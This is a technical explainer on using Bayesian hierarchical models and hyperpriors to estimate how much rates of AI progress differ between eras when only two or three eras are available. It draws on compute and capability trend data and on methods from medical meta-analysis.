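# Estimating how much AI eras differ from only two or three of them

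## AI eras, pooling and the variance between eras

In forecasts of artificial intelligence, an era is a period that the forecaster treats as having a single rate of progress, or the same chance each year of producing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person can. The most common dividing line between eras is around 2010–2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became the leading method. The deep-learning break is the change in rate from the era before those years to the era after.

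Anyone who forecasts from this history has to decide how much weight to give the older decades. If AI research began in 1956, the usual date, the field has a seventy-year record by 2026, and fifty-four of those years come before 2010. Weighting every year equally therefore produces a forecast based mostly on the period before deep learning. Dropping everything before 2010 keeps the more relevant years, but it leaves only sixteen of them and assumes that the earlier decades hold no information about the present.

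Complete pooling treats all eras as having the same rate and estimates it from every year of data. No pooling treats the eras as unrelated and estimates today's rate from today's era alone. Partial pooling moves the eras' estimates part of the way toward each other. How far it should move them depends on how much the true rates vary from era to era, which forecasters can't observe directly and have to infer from the few eras they have.

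### The hierarchical model

The standard tool for partial pooling is a hierarchical model, in which each era has its own rate and the rates come from a shared distribution. This report uses a Bayesian version. The prior is the forecaster's probability distribution over the unknown quantities before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknowns. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total probability is one gives the posterior, the distribution the forecaster should hold after seeing the data.

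For an era labelled e, the model has three lines:

y_e ~ N(θ_e, s_e²)

θ_e ~ N(μ, τ²)

τ ~ a hyperprior

N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. In the top line, y_e is the era's measured rate and θ_e is its true rate. They differ because the measurement rests on a limited number of noisy data points, and the within-era standard error, s_e, is the typical size of the error. In the middle line, the eras' true rates vary around an average, μ, with a between-era standard deviation of τ and so a between-era variance of τ². If τ is 3 points a year, about two-thirds of eras have true rates within 3 points of the average. Since τ is unknown, it needs a prior, which is called a hyperprior because it sits one level above the era rates. The average μ needs a prior too; the examples use a flat one, which favours no value over any other.

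Suppose for a moment that the forecaster knows τ, and that every era has the same standard error s. The best estimate of an era's true rate is then

ȳ + B(y_e − ȳ), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

and ȳ is the average of the measured rates. The reasoning behind B is short. Measured rates vary around μ with a total variance of τ² + s², of which τ² comes from real differences between eras and s² from measurement error. B is the share that is real, so the model keeps that share of each era's distance from the average and treats the rest as noise. It is also the retained fraction, the share of the measured difference between two eras that is left after partial pooling. Setting τ to zero gives complete pooling. As τ grows without limit, B approaches one and the model approaches no pooling. Both of the simple options are therefore special cases of the hierarchical model, each with an extreme assumption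 about τ built in.

The model assumes that the order of the eras carries no information, so before seeing the measurements, the forecaster has no reason to expect the latest era to be faster than the earliest. Someone who thinks that growing investment makes each era faster than the one before can instead let μ rise over time, but that adds another unknown to estimate from the same two or three eras.

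### Measured rates for compute and capability

The longest numerical record of AI is of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and fits exponential trends to three groups of them.

| Era | Systems in the fit | Doubling time, with 95% interval | Rounded | Doublings a year |
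|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 20 months | 0.6 |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 6 months | 2.0 |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 10 months | 1.2 |

The large-scale models are an era only in a loose sense. Their trend ran alongside the deep-learning trend instead of replacing it, and Sevilla and colleagues assigned systems to it partly by intuition. They also acknowledge that the trend's slower growth may be noise.

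The last column matters because the pooled average depends on the scale. The average of a 20-month and a 6-month doubling time is 13 months. Averaging the same two eras as 0.6 and 2.0 doublings a year gives 1.3 a year, or one doubling about every nine months. Doublings a year are the better scale for forecasting because they add up over time.

Averaged over the seventy years from 1952 to 2022, the first two rates in the table come to about 0.84 doublings a year. A decade at that pace multiplies training compute by roughly 340, while a decade at 2.0 doublings a year multiplies it by about a million. Few people would pool these two eras completely, because the data rule it out. The 95% intervals are 0.4 to 0.7 doublings a year before deep learning and 1.3 to 2.8 after it. But compute is an input to AI research, and a forecaster who wants the rate at which AI systems become more capable has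 a much shorter record to work with.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, one of the main measures of AI capability, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the index, and its *Methodology* fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index also has a break between ordinary language models and reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, based on the ten that set a new record on release between March 2023 and February 2025. Among reasoning models it rose by 14 points a year, based on thirteen record-setters between September 2024 and June 2026.

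### The running example

The running example treats these as the rates of two eras, measured at 6 and 14 points a year, each with a standard error of 3. It uses the reasoning-model split in place of the deep-learning break because the index does not go back to 2012. Epoch AI has extended the scores back only to December 2021 and advises caution about scores from before 2023.

The standard error of 3 is an assumption, and a large one. An ordinary straight-line fit to the published scores of the record-setting models gives standard errors of about 1.2 for the non-reasoning rate and 0.6 for the reasoning rate. If there were no other uncertainty, pooling would matter much less. With a standard error of 1, any τ of 3 or more would keep at least nine-tenths of the measured difference. But such fits assume that every score is exact and every record is independent of the last. They also leave out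 any doubt about whether the index tracks AI progress in general. When Epoch AI split the index at April 2024 instead of by type of model, the two rates were about 8 and 15. No comparable set of benchmarks existed in the decades before deep learning, so a capability rate for that period would be far harder to measure, and a wide standard error better reflects the uncertainty a forecaster would face.

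With the assumed errors, the measured difference of 8 points a year has a standard error of about 4.2 (the square root of 3² + 3²), so it lies a little under two standard errors from zero. That is suggestive of a real break without being decisive, and the pooled estimates vary widely with τ:

| τ (points a year) | Retained fraction | Estimate for the older era | Estimate for the current era |
|---|---|---|---|
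| 0 (complete pooling) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| No limit (no pooling) | 1 | 6 | 14 |

Over five years, the difference between 10 and 14 points a year adds up to 20 index points, the same as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The rows use the same two measured rates and differ only in τ. A full Bayesian analysis has to average over the rows, with weights that come partly from the data and partly from the hyperprior.

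### What forecasters do in practice

Forecasters have mostly chosen by hand whether to pool eras or split them, though they sometimes test the choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability and scores each on how well it predicts later results from earlier ones. One candidate is a single straight line through all the models, which amounts to complete pooling. Another is a pair of independent lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which is no pooling. The pair did best on three measures and the single line on the fourth. This is evidence about which extreme predicts better, but none of the eight candidates uses the older slope to partly inform the estimate of the newer one.

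*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments efficiently, also fits separate trends before and after a break, in this case in December 2025. It finds that the systems' advantage in experimental compute doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it. The 95% interval on the later figure, 1.7 to 5.0 months, allows for uncertainty about when the break happened, but it doesn't use the earlier trend to inform the later rate. This assumes that the older data are irrelevant to that rate, which may be right.

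Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* defends counting only the present era. It argues that the best forecast extrapolates the current scaling of large language models, in part because any new paradigm would probably start where they stop and continue at the same rate. This is an odd combination in the hierarchical model, because ignoring past eras requires a large τ, while expecting the next era to match this one requires a τ near zero. Someone could hold both views, but would need a reason why eras used to differ and will stop differing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a paper from February 2026, is much less optimistic. It models base and reasoning capabilities as separate components and projects a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives on the scale of reasoning. Its forecast therefore depends on how often such breakthroughs come and how large they are,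 and two components provide little evidence about either.

No published AGI forecast appears to estimate a variance between eras. The closest in vocabulary is Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, but its "hyperprior" covers rival rules for updating on AGI's absence, with weights Davidson chose by intuition. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from a trend, measured by the evaluation group METR, in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and adjusts it for changes in computing power, labour and the automation of research. AI Futures Project says that data ground only some of the parameters and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, covers expert surveys, prediction markets,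 compute-based models and trend extrapolation, but does not list hierarchical models of eras among the main methods.

Bayesian work on AI trends has mostly addressed other questions. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four trend shapes to METR's results with a Bayesian model and finds that they match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. This uncertainty is about the shape of one curve, whereas the hierarchical model estimates how much rates vary across several eras.

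The nearest working example of the method is the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index moved to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, two months after the organisation drew the data for the rates of 6 and 14. In the new version, every benchmark has a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with an AI model's capability. The slopes come from a shared distribution, whose spread has a hyperprior with a median of 0.5 on the Bayesian model's internal scale. The model of eras has the same structure, with eras in place of benchmarks. The index has many benchmarks, each adding some evidence about how much benchmarks differ, whereas a forecaster who applies the method to the history of AI has only two or three eras.

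## Why two or three eras say so little about the variance

The measured rates give some evidence about τ, the between-era standard deviation. The marginal likelihood of τ shows how much they narrow it down. It is the probability of the measured rates under each value of τ, averaged over the unknown true rates and their unknown average μ. Combined with the hyperprior, it gives the posterior for τ. With two eras, the marginal likelihood is low and wide, so it doesn't bring forecasters with very different hyperpriors to nearly the same posterior, as a tall, narrow peak would.

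### The marginal likelihood for two eras

In the hierarchical model, an era's measured rate is normally distributed around μ with variance τ² + s_e². Subtracting one era's measured rate from the other's cancels μ. The difference, d, has a mean of zero and a variance of 2τ² + s₁² + s₂². Since μ has a flat prior, the overall level of the two rates carries no information about τ, and d holds all the evidence there is. The marginal likelihood is the normal density of d:

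L(τ) ∝ (2τ² + s₁² + s₂²)^(−1/2) · exp(−d² / [2(2τ² + s₁² + s₂²)])

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponential factor rises with τ, because a large difference would be surprising if eras hardly varied. The first factor falls with τ, because a wide distribution spreads its probability over many differences that did not occur. The two balance where 2τ² + s₁² + s₂² equals d², which puts the peak at

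τ² = (d² − s₁² − s₂²) / 2

If the right-hand side is negative, the peak is at τ = 0. This happens whenever the measured rates are closer together than √(s₁² + s₂²), the standard error of their difference.

In the running example d is 8 and the two squared standard errors add up to 18, so the peak is at τ² = 23, or τ ≈ 4.8 points a year. The likelihood falls away slowly on both sides:

| τ (points a year) | Likelihood relative to the peak | Retained fraction |
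|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.19 | over 0.99 |

Every value of τ from 0 to 17 has at least half the likelihood of the best one. At τ = 0 the model pools the eras completely, and at τ = 17 it keeps 97% of the measured difference between them. The likelihoods of any two degrees of pooling in this range therefore differ by at most a factor of two, which is very weak evidence for one over the other.

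The position of the peak is not a reliable estimate either. Medical statisticians know this well from meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. They use the same model, with trials in place of eras, and often have very few trials. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (Röver, 2017) cites counts showing that the meta-analyses in the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical reviews, had a median of three studies each. In another count, 57% of the library's estimates of the variance between studies were exactly zero.

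*Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2016) examines the case of two trials, where several standard estimators of τ² coincide with the formula for the peak. The formula gave zero for four of five real pairs of trials of treatments for rare diseases, where there was reason to suspect differences between the trials. Friede and colleagues also simulated pairs of trials. When the true τ was two and a half times the standard error of each trial, a large spread by medical standards, the estimate was still zero in 29% of pairs. By the same calculation, if the true τ between eras were 4.8 and each era's rate had a standard error of 3, the peak would be at zero for about 40% of pairs of eras. A forecaster who used the peak as the estimate would then pool the eras completely, even though the true τ was substantial.

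### Two open ends

The likelihood neither rules out τ = 0 nor sets an upper limit on τ. L(0) is above zero whenever the rates have measurement error, since error alone could have produced any difference. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, concludes that, in general, data from a hierarchical model can never rule out a variance of zero between groups. The data can still make zero very implausible. With standard errors of 1 instead of 3, the likelihood at τ = 0 in the running example would be about a millionth of the peak.

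When τ is large, the exponential factor is close to one, so the likelihood L shrinks only in proportion to 1/τ. Doubling τ then only halves L, because two eras could land just 8 points apart by luck even if eras varied enormously.

More eras make the upper end fall faster. For J eras, the marginal likelihood that Röver derives is, with v_e = τ² + s_e²,

L(τ) ∝ (Σ 1/v_e)^(−1/2) · Π v_e^(−1/2) · exp(−½ Σ (y_e − μ̂)² / v_e)

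Here Σ adds over the eras, Π multiplies over them, and μ̂ is the average of the measured rates, weighted by 1/v_e. With two eras this reduces to the formula for d. When τ is large, every v_e is close to τ². The product then shrinks like τ^−J and the first factor grows like τ, so together they shrink like τ^−(J−1). Estimating μ uses one era's worth of information, which leaves J − 1 independent differences, and each contributes a factor of 1/τ.

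This slow decline rules out the obvious neutral choice, a flat prior that gives every positive value of τ the same weight. A posterior is called proper if its total area is finite and improper if it isn't, in which case no rescaling can make its probabilities add up to one. Under a flat prior the posterior has the same shape as L, and with two eras the area under L is infinite: the stretch from τ = 100 to 1,000 contributes as much as the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000, and so on without end. Gelman describes the result as "essentially concluding" that τ is infinite, so that the model does no pooling. He finds this reasonable in one sense, since one or two groups provide little information about how much pooling is right. But he also finds it awkward, because the prior fixes the answer in advance, and it would be the same whether the measured rates were 6 and 14 or 9.9 and 10.1.

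Making the prior flat on another scale does not help. A prior that is flat on the logarithm of τ puts infinite weight close to zero, and because L(0) is positive, the posterior is improper for any number of eras. A prior that is flat on the variance τ² puts even more weight on large values than one that is flat on τ, and it needs at least four eras to give a proper posterior. *Posterior propriety and admissibility of hyperpriors in normal hierarchical models* proves the corresponding conditions for groups measured on several quantities at once. One condition limits the prior near zero, and another limits its tail. The tail condition becomes easier to satisfy as the number of groups grows.

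With three eras, a flat prior on τ does give a proper posterior, but its mean is infinite because the likelihood falls like 1/τ² at large τ. Sevilla and colleagues measured training compute growing at 0.6, 2.0 and 1.2 doublings a year in three eras. If we ignore measurement error, these rates give τ a posterior median of 1.5 doublings a year, about twice their standard deviation. The central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.44 to 32, and compute growing at 32 doublings a year would double every eleven days.

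Gelman ran into the same problem with data on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test scored from 200 to 800. With data from eight schools, a flat prior on the standard deviation between schools worked well, and most of the posterior lay below 20 points. When he kept only the first three schools, the posterior had an extremely long right tail that included unreasonably high values.

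### What perfect measurement would leave unknown

Forecasters can measure each era better to some extent. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty in its two index rates by refitting the trends to 500 resampled versions of the index, and more benchmarks or models would narrow the range of slopes. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the index's new method, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The choice of curve is also uncertain. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had accelerated, it found that several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as the pair of straight lines, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. But suppose the forecaster knew that the true rates were exactly 6 and 14.

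Setting both standard errors to zero, as if measurement were perfect, rules out small values of τ but barely changes the relative likelihood of large ones. The likelihood at τ = 0 falls from 0.53 of the peak to zero, and at τ = 1 it falls from 0.60 to about a millionth. The peak moves from τ = 4.8 to τ = 5.7. At τ = 15 the relative likelihood only rises from 0.57 to 0.58, and at τ = 50 it stays at 0.19.

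The reason is that τ describes variation among eras, and however well the forecaster measures two eras, there are still only two of them. Once the rates are exact, the uncertainty in τ has a simple form. Let S be the sample standard deviation of the J rates. For normally distributed rates, (J − 1)S²/τ² follows a chi-square distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of J − 1 squared standard normal variables. Taking the values of τ for which the observed S is neither in the lowest nor in the highest 2.5% of that distribution gives a 95% confidence interval, with no prior needed:

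| Number of eras | Lower limit for τ | Upper limit for τ | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 × S | 32 × S | 72 |
| 3 | 0.52 × S | 6.3 × S | 12 |
| 5 | 0.60 × S | 2.9 × S | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.69 × S | 1.8 × S | 2.7 |
| 30 | 0.80 × S | 1.3 × S | 1.7 |

For the two index rates, S is 5.7 and the 95% interval for τ runs from 2.5 to 181 points a year. Two eras would differ by 8 points or more only 2.5% of the time if τ were 2.5, and by 8 points or less only 2.5% of the time if it were 181. For the three compute rates, S is 0.70 and the interval runs from 0.37 to 4.4 doublings a year. The third era cuts the ratio of the upper limit to the lower from 72 to 12. That is a large improvement, but τ is still uncertain by an order of magnitude, and the improvement depends on counting the large-scale models as a separate era.

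A between-era spread of 181 points a year is absurd given the index's history. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The frontier therefore rose by roughly 48 points in more than three and a half years. With τ at 181, many eras would have rates of hundreds of points a year, in either direction. The forecaster is right to dismiss this, but does so on the basis of general knowledge about AI, which has to enter a Bayesian model through the hyperprior.

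In the same record, Claude Fable 5.2 scored above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. If it is counted as one more model in the current era, its score makes the estimate of that era's rate more precise, but the number of eras is still two. The score could help narrow the estimate of τ only if the model belonged to a new era, and one score above the trend cannot establish that.

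Real intervals are wider than those in the table because real rates are measured with error. If the standard errors in the running example are exactly 3, the lower limit drops from 2.5 to zero and the upper limit hardly moves. Having to estimate the size of the errors too makes the problem harder. Cisewski and Hannig (2012), in *Generalized Fiducial Inference for Normal Linear Mixed Models*, note that exact intervals for a single variance component are generally unavailable even in simple models, and that a common approximation covers the true value less often than it should in small samples. The chi-square intervals also assume that era rates are normally distributed, which nobody can check with two or three eras.

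### Weak identification

A parameter is weakly identified when the data barely favour some of its values over others, so that its posterior stays close to its prior. In the running example, τ is weakly identified over most of the range that matters. Take τ = 1, which keeps a tenth of the measured difference between the eras, and τ = 15, which keeps 96% of it. Their likelihoods are 0.60 and 0.57 of the peak. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these likelihoods, so a forecaster who starts out thinking τ = 1 three times as probable as τ = 15 ends up thinking it 3.1 times as probable. A forecaster who starts with the opposite odds also barely changes them. Both have updated correctly on the same data, but they still disagree about whether to keep most of the measured difference between the eras.

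Strict non-identification is a different condition, in which no amount of data of the same kind could separate the values. It would arise here if the forecaster had one measured rate per era and the measurement errors had the same unknown variance s² in every era. The distribution of the rates would then depend on τ² and s² only through their sum. With a thousand eras, the forecaster could estimate the sum very precisely but still couldn't tell how much of it was real variation. If the standard errors are known, τ is identified and the chi-square intervals keep shrinking as eras accumulate, but AI forecasters have too few eras for the intervals to be narrow.

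The Bayesian definition, which *The Bayesian Way* (2025) credits to the statistician Philip Dawid, divides the unknowns into two parts. The second part is unidentified if the data add nothing about it once the first is known. In the thousand-era example, the total variance is the first part and τ is the second. *The Bayesian Way*, following Dale Poirier, also explains that a forecaster may still learn something about an unidentified parameter. If the total variance turns out to be small, τ cannot be large, because τ² is part of the total. So you can't tell whether a parameter is identified from how far its posterior has moved from its prior.

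How much weak identification matters is debatable. On a strict Bayesian view it need not matter, because a wide posterior accurately reflects what the forecaster knows and the calculation is still valid. *Weak separation in mixture models and implications for principal stratification* (2016) acknowledges this view, but it also tests how Bayesian estimates perform in repeated use, in models that divide a population into hidden groups that are hard to tell apart. With some default priors, the posterior mean and median showed the same pathological behaviour as the non-Bayesian estimates. Those models differ from a model of AI eras, so the result does not carry over directly. It is still a reason for concern here, because the strict Bayesian defence assumes that the prior expresses what the forecaster believes, and a software package's default prior usually doesn't.

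*Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) describes a problem similar to the forecaster's, in which a simple model is implausible and an expanded model identifies the parameter of interest too weakly to support strong conclusions. Here the simple model is complete pooling, and the expanded one is the hierarchical model. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* argues that the expanded model can still be useful, for instance by showing what data to collect next. In this case the data needed are more eras, which are hard to get. Ten eras would bring the upper and lower limits on τ within a factor of three of each other, but AI has produced only two or three eras in about seventy years.

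### The spread that happened and the spread that could have

We can be very unsure about τ even when the two eras plainly differ, partly because "the spread between eras" has two meanings, which Gelman (2005) separates in *Analysis of variance*. The realised spread is the standard deviation of the true rates of the eras that happened. The population spread, which is τ in the hierarchical model, is the standard deviation of the distribution from which those eras came and from which a new era would come.

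With two eras, the realised spread is the difference between their true rates divided by √2. In the running example, the estimate is 5.7 points a year, with a standard error of 3. Using the smaller errors from straight-line fits to the index, 1.2 and 0.6, would lower that standard error to about 1. Better measurement could reduce it further, but would not improve the estimate of the population spread in the same way. Gelman uses the case of two groups, each with plentiful data, to show how much the two quantities can differ. The estimate of the realised variance is accurate in that case, but the only evidence about the population variance is a single quantity proportional to a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom.

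The spread a forecaster needs depends on the question. Whether AI progress sped up when reasoning models arrived is a question about two particular eras, so a forecaster can mostly answer it from the measured difference and its standard error. Predicting the rate of the next era requires the population spread, and so does partial pooling, because the retained fraction depends on τ. In his *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"*, Gelman agrees that population quantities are the relevant ones for predicting new groups, and adds that they are inherently hard to estimate even with five groups.

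Forecasters who use past AI eras to learn about the present or the future are treating those eras as part of a larger hypothetical population, which is a way of stating how different they expect eras to be. *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, a response to Gelman's paper, defends this kind of assumption with the example of researchers who study all fifty US states in search of a general law. They usually treat the states as part of a larger hypothetical population, although no further states exist. One could object that AI has had only the eras it has had, and that a population of eras is a fiction. The objection has some force, because nobody can draw a larger sample from a hypothetical population to check the estimate.

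It is also a mistake to use the realised spread as if it were τ. Friede and colleagues show the consequences in meta-analysis, where the standard method treats the estimated τ as exact. When there are few trials, its intervals for the average effect are too narrow. A well-known correction allows for the uncertainty in τ, but with two trials it often makes the intervals too wide. In one example, two trials of drugs to prevent organ rejection in children after liver transplants each had a statistically significant result. The corrected 95% interval for their combined odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, ran from 0 to 129.

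The gap between the two spreads is clearest when predicting a third era. Suppose again that the true rates of the two index eras are exactly 6 and 14 points a year, so we know the realised spread perfectly. The standard 95% prediction interval for the rate of a third era drawn from the same normal distribution still runs from −78 to 98.

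## How each hyperprior fills the gap

The likelihood from two eras rules out neither very small nor very large values of τ, so the hyperprior determines how much posterior weight those values get.

Statisticians use several standard families of hyperprior. In the table, A is a scale in the same units as the rates, ν (the degrees of freedom) sets how heavy the tail is, and ε is a small positive number. The densities omit constant factors.

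| Hyperprior | Density of τ | Value at τ = 0 | Tail | Posterior with two eras | Posterior with three eras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on τ | 1 | Positive | Flat | Improper | Proper, infinite mean |
| Half-Cauchy | 1 / (1 + τ²/A²) | Positive | 1/τ² | Finite mean, infinite variance | Finite variance |
| Half-t | [1 + τ²/(νA²)]^(−(ν+1)/2) | Positive | 1/τ^(ν+1) | Finite variance if ν > 1 | Finite variance |
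| Half-normal | exp(−τ²/(2A²)) | Positive | Falls faster than any power of τ | Finite variance | Finite variance |
| Uniform on log τ | 1/τ | Infinite | 1/τ | Improper | Improper |
| Inverse-gamma(ε, ε) on τ² | τ^(−2ε−1) · exp(−ε/τ²) | Zero | 1/τ^(2ε+1) | Proper, depends on ε | Proper, depends on ε |

The tail of the posterior is the tail of the prior multiplied by that of the likelihood, which falls as 1/τ for two eras and 1/τ² for three. The last row starts from an inverse-gamma(a, b) prior on the variance τ², whose density is proportional to (τ²)^(−a−1) · exp(−b/τ²). Changing the variable from τ² to τ multiplies the density by 2τ.

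### Uniform priors and the half-t family

A forecaster with two eras can't use a uniform prior on all positive values of τ, but can use one with an upper limit. The limit then largely determines the result. In the running example, the posterior median of τ is 8.4 points a year with a limit of 20, about 21 with a limit of 100, and 66 with a limit of 1,000. Gelman recommends starting from a uniform prior only when there are about five groups or more. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, add that a sharp cutoff is hard to justify because it treats a value just below the limit as perfectly plausible and one just above it as impossible.

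The half-t family declines gradually instead. A half-t variable is the absolute value of one that follows Student's t distribution. Setting ν to 1 gives the half-Cauchy, and letting ν grow without limit gives the half-normal. All of these densities are nearly flat close to zero, and they differ mainly in the tail. At τ = 4A, the half-Cauchy density is a seventeenth of its height at zero, while the half-normal density is about a three-thousandth of its height there.

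With two eras, a half-Cauchy prior gives τ a posterior with a finite mean but an infinite variance. At large τ, the likelihood falls like 1/τ and the prior like 1/τ², so the posterior density falls like 1/τ³. The posterior mean of τ is the integral of τ times this density, which is finite because the integrand falls like 1/τ². For the mean of τ², the integrand falls only like 1/τ, so the integral grows with the logarithm of its upper limit and is infinite. More generally, with J eras and a half-t prior with ν degrees of freedom, the mean of τ^k is finite only if k is less than J + ν − 1.

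With a half-Cauchy of scale 5, the running example gives τ a posterior median of 4.4 and a mean of 7.0. If the forecaster truncates the posterior at a large value, each tenfold increase in the cutoff adds about 99 to the mean of τ². Software that samples from the posterior will still report a standard deviation for τ, but that figure won't converge as it draws more samples. The forecaster can still estimate the current era's rate, because the retained fraction can't exceed one however large τ becomes.

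A third era makes the variance finite, and the half-Cauchy then trims the tail reasonably well. For the three rates of compute growth, again ignoring measurement error, a half-Cauchy with a scale of 1 lowers the posterior median of τ from 1.5 doublings a year under the flat prior to 0.85, and the upper end of the central 95% interval from 32 to 3.0. The new upper end is believable, though much of the improvement came from choosing a scale of 1.

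### Why inverse-gamma(ε, ε) is not neutral

For years the usual "noninformative" choice was an inverse-gamma prior on τ² with both parameters set to the same small number, often 0.001. Examples in the manual for BUGS, a widely used program for Bayesian analysis, helped spread it. The prior is also mathematically convenient because, given the true era rates and their average, the posterior for τ² is another inverse-gamma.

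Röver and colleagues explain why the convenience is misleading. The inverse-gamma is the natural prior for the variance of numbers that the analyst observes directly. If any two of those numbers differ, the variance can't be zero, so it does no harm that the inverse-gamma's density vanishes there. In a hierarchical model, however, measurement error could account for the whole difference, so the variance could be zero, and the inverse-gamma excludes that possibility.

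Although the prior density is zero at τ = 0, it is high at small values of τ. With ε = 0.001, it peaks at τ ≈ 0.045 and then falls roughly like 1/τ. In the running example, the likelihood is highest at τ = 4.8, where the prior density is about 1/66 of its peak. A forecaster who chose this prior to avoid taking a position has therefore given a strong relative preference to eras that are almost identical.

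Liu (2025), in *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models*, objects that priors like this one put disproportionate weight near zero, while Röver and colleagues object that inverse-gamma priors often give too much probability to very large values. Both objections are right. With ε = 0.001, about 98% of the prior probability lies above τ = 1,000 points a year, but it is spread over such an enormous range that the density there is tiny. Multiplying by the likelihood removes almost all of that probability, leaving the narrow peak near zero and a broad hump where the likelihood is high. The balance between the two depends on ε.

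Making ε smaller doesn't make the prior more neutral. As ε approaches zero, the prior density approaches 1/τ, the uniform prior on log τ, and the posterior moves toward a spike at zero instead of settling on a proper limit. In the running example, the posterior median of τ falls from 3.0 with ε = 0.01 to 2.2 with ε = 0.001, 0.53 with ε = 10⁻⁶, and 0.10 with ε = 10⁻⁹. On a logarithmic axis, as Gelman points out, inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) would look like the flattest of the priors he compares, so its apparent neutrality comes from the choice of axis.

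The prior also depends on the units of the rates. Suppose three forecasters all use inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on the same data from the running example, but one records progress in points a month, one in points a year and one in points a decade. After they convert their results to points a year, their posterior medians for τ are 4.6, 2.2 and 0.9.

Rates of progress are slopes, and Röver and colleagues warn that slopes need particular care. A slope per week is seven times the same slope per day, so the plausible spread between slopes is also seven times as large. With a half-t prior, the analyst can multiply the scale A by the same factor and get an equivalent posterior. Inverse-gamma(ε, ε) has no separate scale to convert, because changing ε changes both the location of the peak and the weight of the tail.

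### Gelman's eight schools and three schools

Gelman made these problems widely known using estimates of the effect of SAT coaching at each of eight schools. He fitted the same model with three priors that analysts had used as noninformative and compared the posteriors for the standard deviation between schools.

Gelman judged that the uniform prior did not constrain the result. The inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior gave a lower posterior mean and median, and so more pooling. Its density is concentrated between 0.5 and 5 points, where the likelihood is almost flat, so the posterior closely matched the prior. The distortion was worse with inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001), whose peak is even sharper and closer to zero.

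The same thing happens with the two AI eras. Inverse-gamma(1, 1) puts about 94% of its probability on τ between 0.5 and 5, with a median of 1.2. The posterior median in the running example is 1.3, even though the likelihood peaks at 4.8.

With only three schools, the uniform prior left too long a tail, so Gelman replaced it with a half-Cauchy. He set its scale to 25, a bit higher than he expected the true spread to be. A spread of more than 100 points between schools would be very surprising on the SAT. The half-Cauchy stays high over the plausible range below about 50 points and falls off gently after that. It removed much of the unrealistic tail and left the lower part of the posterior looking like the likelihood.

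Gelman calls such a prior weakly informative, meaning that it deliberately contains less information than the analyst has, but enough to exclude absurd results. He also treats any such prior as provisional. If the posterior contains values that the analyst finds implausible, the analyst knows something that the prior left out and should add it to the prior.

The three-schools example is the closest of Gelman's cases to a forecast from AI eras, but its success depended on his being able to set a rough ceiling for the spread between schools, using the test's scoring range and ordinary experience of coaching. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no maximum score, and nobody has comparable experience of how much eras of AI progress can differ. A forecaster who uses the half-Cauchy therefore still has to find another basis for choosing its scale, which Gelman set to 25.

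### From the half-Cauchy to the half-normal

Polson and Scott (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default prior. One of their reasons is that the likelihood doesn't vanish at τ = 0, so a prior that does vanish there will push the posterior away from zero. The push is strongest for small values of τ, where pooling helps most.

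Polson and Scott also judge the half-Cauchy by how accurate its estimates are in repeated use. They compare it with the James–Stein estimator, a classical method that pulls several estimates toward a common point. For three or more means, James–Stein has a lower expected total squared error than the unpooled estimates, whatever the true means are. In their calculations for 7 and 15 means, the half-Cauchy did better than James–Stein when the true means were close to the common point, and remained competitive elsewhere. Some related priors did even better near that point but had larger errors at other values. In one example with ten means, the expected total squared error was 10 without pooling and 8.6 with the half-Cauchy. They conclude that the half-Cauchy is a sensible middle ground, but say there is "no iron-clad reason" to choose it.

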